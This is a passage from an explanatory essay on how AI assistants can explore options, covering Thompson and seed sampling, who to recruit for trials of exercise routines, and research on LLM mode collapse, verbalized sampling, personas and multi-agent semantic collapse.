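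A single draw for the whole group has a similar fault. Barnea and colleagues analyse this version because their cooperation scheme works best when everyone does the same thing. Their upper bound on each member's regret includes a term equal to the number of options, which doesn't shrink as the group grows. If everyone tries the same option in each round, even a huge group needs a round for every option. With separate draws, a group can test many options at once. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes this as an advantage in drug discovery and program writing, where researchers want to evaluate many candidates in parallel.

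But separate draws cause trouble when a trial takes several weeks. Suppose an exercise programme needs six weeks to show an effect, and the runners ask for advice every week. If the assistant makes a new draw each time and its belief doesn't change, about 95% of them will switch routines at least once and complete neither.

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's solution is seed sampling, in which each agent draws a random number, its seed, once. Agents with different seeds try different things, and each agent sticks with its option until new data gives it a reason to change.

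In a simple version for the runners, the assistant gives each of them a seed between 0 and 1. A runner with a seed of 0.95 judges B by the 95th percentile of the current belief about its success rate, and a runner with a seed of 0.7 uses the 70th. These percentiles start at 95% and 70%, both above A's 60%, so both runners try B. If only 9 of B's first 20 results are successes, the percentiles fall to about 63% and 51%. The second runner switches to A, while the first continues with B and keeps supplying information about it.

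*Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested this method on agents learning to balance a pole on a moving cart. As the number of agents grew, the score that agents with seeds reached within 20 seconds of learning rose quickly to a high level. With the other methods, the score rose much more slowly or not at all.

Seeds don't limit how many people explore, so *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (2026) allows parallel trials only while one more would still provide a minimum amount of information. In the runners' case, the 50th result adds only about 0.05 successes a week, so a provider with a short horizon should stop before that. The provider could also start with 50 runners and then use Thompson sampling. If 20 of the 50 succeeded, Thompson sampling would send about two of the next 1,000 runners to B. If 31 succeeded, it would send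 about 600, with little risk because the two options would look almost equally good.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* warns that the method can explore too much when time is short, and that greedier methods usually do better when little active exploration is needed. In a changing world, an assistant should never stop exploring entirely. A simple way to ensure this is to reduce the weight of old results slightly each period. If the weight falls by 1% per period and each period adds one result, the assistant never has the equivalent of more than about 100 results for an option, so some uncertainty always remains.

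### Who should try it

An assistant can also show several routines and let the runner choose. If it adds B to everyone's shortlist and one runner in 20 picks B, the assistant gets 50 trials a week without assigning anybody to B. Like other volunteers, though, runners who pick B may not be typical. Randomly changing which unfamiliar routine appears on the list, or where it appears, would make comparisons fairer.

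*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* reports simulations of such lists in which users look through the items in order and click on the first one that appeals to them. The system learns about every item the user saw, including those passed over. With 1,000 items and lists of 100, the total regret was 72 for Thompson sampling, 135 for a greedy rule and 1,223 for a standard optimistic rule. The optimistic rule explored so badly that it did much worse than the greedy rule, which didn't explore at all. Careful tuning improved the optimistic rule greatly, and with 50 items and lists of ten it did slightly better than Thompson sampling. But a click only shows that an option looks attractive, and an assistant would still have to find out whether the exercise worked.

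Users could also decide how much to explore. Bianchi (2025), in *Exploration on Demand*, built a film recommender that groups similar films and lets users set what share of their list comes from groups they rarely watch. For lists of ten films based on 50 past choices, exploration reduced the average similarity between films from 0.34 to 0.26. However, only about 2% of these lists contained a film that the user had rated highly, compared with 80% for a standard recommender. The figure was only 3% without exploration, so most of the gap came from Bianchi's underlying recommender.

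Bianchi had a language model play 300 users and choose between lists with and without exploration. The share of simulated users who preferred exploration ranged from 38% to 73%, depending on the length of the list and of the viewing history. A control that lets users choose how much exploration they get mainly serves the person who sets it. Someone who wants to discover new films will turn it up, but a runner who only wants their knee to get better will turn it down and free-ride on other people's exploration.

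An assistant can reduce the number of successes lost to trials by looking for people who have little to lose. Suppose option A works for only 50% of a group of 100 runners, and for about 61% of the other 900. On average, 50 volunteers from the smaller group would lose nothing by trying B, while 50 from the larger group would lose 5.6 successes. But B might also work differently for people whom A doesn't help, so the assistant would need some results from other runners before recommending it to everyone.

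The assistant could also exclude any option whose expected payoff is below a chosen minimum, as *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* suggests. With a minimum of 55%, it would not assign anyone to B at the start, because B's expected success rate is 50%. It could still add B later if similar routines did well. A higher minimum protects participants but makes a learning failure more likely, so the assistant might apply it only to people for whom a bad result would be serious.

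### Finding options worth testing

The calculations so far assume that somebody has already thought of B. Testing several new options can be worth far more than testing one many times. Suppose the assistant has ten untested routines, each with a separate success rate anywhere from 0 to 100%. If it gives each routine to five runners, it uses the same 50 runners as before and still loses 5 successes. But the average gain from then on is 232 successes a week instead of 78, because at least one of the ten is likely to be very good. If the ten routines are the same exercise in different words, the gain is 78 again.

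This example is optimistic, since the tenth idea is usually less promising than the first, but it shows why it matters whether a language model can suggest options that are different and plausible. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested this by having models propose a few candidates, which a standard bandit algorithm then tried over 1,000 rounds.

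In one test, the models picked films from a catalogue of 1,682 for each of 943 users. The table shows the average total reward, out of a possible 1,000.

| Source of the candidates | 10 candidates | 19 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 735 | 675 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 672 | 678 |
| Random films | 570 | 600 |
| One random film per genre | – | 617 |

Both models did better than random selection. Mistral did worse with 19 candidates than with ten, probably because the algorithm had to spend more rounds testing weak ones. Models also did well when proposing titles for scientific papers or answers to philosophical questions. Three or four candidates usually worked best for the philosophical questions. Asking for diverse suggestions made little difference.

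The last two tests rewarded suggestions for resembling one particular title or answer, so they don't show whether the models can find a treatment that works. The models were also worse at using the results than at making suggestions. On harder tasks, where the best choice depended on the situation, every model did worse than linear regression, a simple statistical method. The newest model tested was GPT-5.2, and current models may do better. But an assistant can use a language model to suggest routines and ordinary software to assign them and analyse the results.

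Letting the model do the random assignment is risky for a similar reason. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reviews evidence that language models can often describe a probability distribution accurately but are poor at making choices that follow it. An assistant told to recommend B to 5% of runners might recommend it far more or less often. The paper proposes a prompt that uses random strings as a source of randomness, but a provider that controls the software can use a random number generator instead.

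### Getting varied suggestions from one model

By default, models tend to repeat a few familiar answers, which researchers call mode collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this to the people who rate answers during training. The paper reports that, across 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, raters gave higher overall scores to the more typical text.

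Training then exaggerates this preference. Among equally good answers, the probability of an answer after training is proportional to

(its original probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Here α measures how much raters favour typical text, and β measures how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose stretching and strengthening are equally good, and a model originally suggested stretching 60% of the time and strengthening 40%. If γ is 5, it will suggest stretching 88% of the time after training.

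*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes the lack of variety in answers to the training formula, which can make a majority's favourite answer far more common than the majority's share would justify. It proposes a formula with a separate control for diversity, which makes answers more varied with less loss of quality than raising the temperature.

Verbalized sampling needs no new training. The user or the provider asks the model for, say, five answers instead of one, along with the probability of each. They can also ask that each answer have a probability below 10%, and lowering this limit makes the answers more varied. Zhang and colleagues found that the method made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. Human ratings rose by about 26%, and tests showed no loss of factual accuracy or safety. More capable models benefited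 more, but quality fell when the model had to give too many answers to a single request.

A probability of 5% is roughly the model's estimate of how often such an answer would appear in its training text, not the chance that a knee routine will work. The assistant still needs separate evidence about which suggestions are safe and promising enough to try.

Another option is to have the assistant answer as different personas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) used ten AI personas with different creative outlooks to supply story ideas to human writers. The ideas varied significantly between personas, though each persona's own ideas were similar to one another. For the runners, one persona might be a physiotherapist, another a sprint coach and a third a doctor who treats older patients. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity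 in Large Language Models* (2026) increases variety by having a model think in several languages, which also broadens the cultural knowledge in its answers.

Developers can also build variety into the model. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to produce different kinds of answers on demand, and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) does something similar with special markers, one for each kind of answer. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) changes the model's weights directly. When models were asked to list unrelated words, each model's ten most common words originally made up about 26% of its answers, and the method cut this share by 10 percentage points. In paragraph-long answers, it reduced repetition by only about 5%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) treats too much variety, as well as too little, as a fault to correct.

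### Combining several models

Using several models could help if each gives different answers. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 18 models produce 50 answers to each of 1,000 open-ended questions. They measured diversity coverage, which is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the best possible score for 50 answers. Repeated answers therefore add nothing to the score, and unusual but useless ones add little.

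| How the model was chosen | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|
| A random model for each question | 18.1% |
| The best single model for all questions | 23.8% |
| A trained router | 26.3% |
| The best model for each question, known in advance | 33.0% |

Mixing models at random was worse than always using the best one. The router, a small program that predicts which model will do best on a question, achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement, but its advantage was smaller on a different set of questions. Liu and colleagues also found that asking for all the answers in a single prompt gave more variety than asking for one or two at a time.

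These methods produce a varied set of answers to one request. Keeping a group of models exploring over a long period seems much harder. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let groups of three AI agents talk to one another for up to 1,000 rounds, with no set task and no outside information. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of their messages soon stopped moving far from where it began. Human discussions on Reddit about the same topics, matched for length, covered a significantly wider range of meanings.

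Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of remedy, including different personas, explicit requests for diversity, larger groups and mixtures of models. None reliably restored coherent variety. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made the vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, about 36 times as large, but its measured range of meanings within a conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training one model to be more diverse made separate conversations differ more, but only because each degenerated into different nonsense.

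This doesn't contradict the gains from verbalized sampling or personas, because Kong and colleagues measured how conversations developed over hundreds of rounds. They also tested only one or a few versions of each remedy, usually with three conversations per model, so other versions might work. The closest parallel would be a team of AI agents that brainstorms knee routines for weeks without hearing from any runners. Its later proposals might differ from its early ones mainly in wording.

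An assistant that collects results from real users receives information from outside, unlike a closed system of this kind. When a routine that everyone expected to fail succeeds in 40 of 50 trials, the models get new information. Kong and colleagues interrupted some conversations with random material every 30 rounds, which didn't help, but random material contains no information about what works. They recommend continually supplying such systems with new data and perspectives, but they didn't test whether real outcomes would keep the models' suggestions from narrowing.
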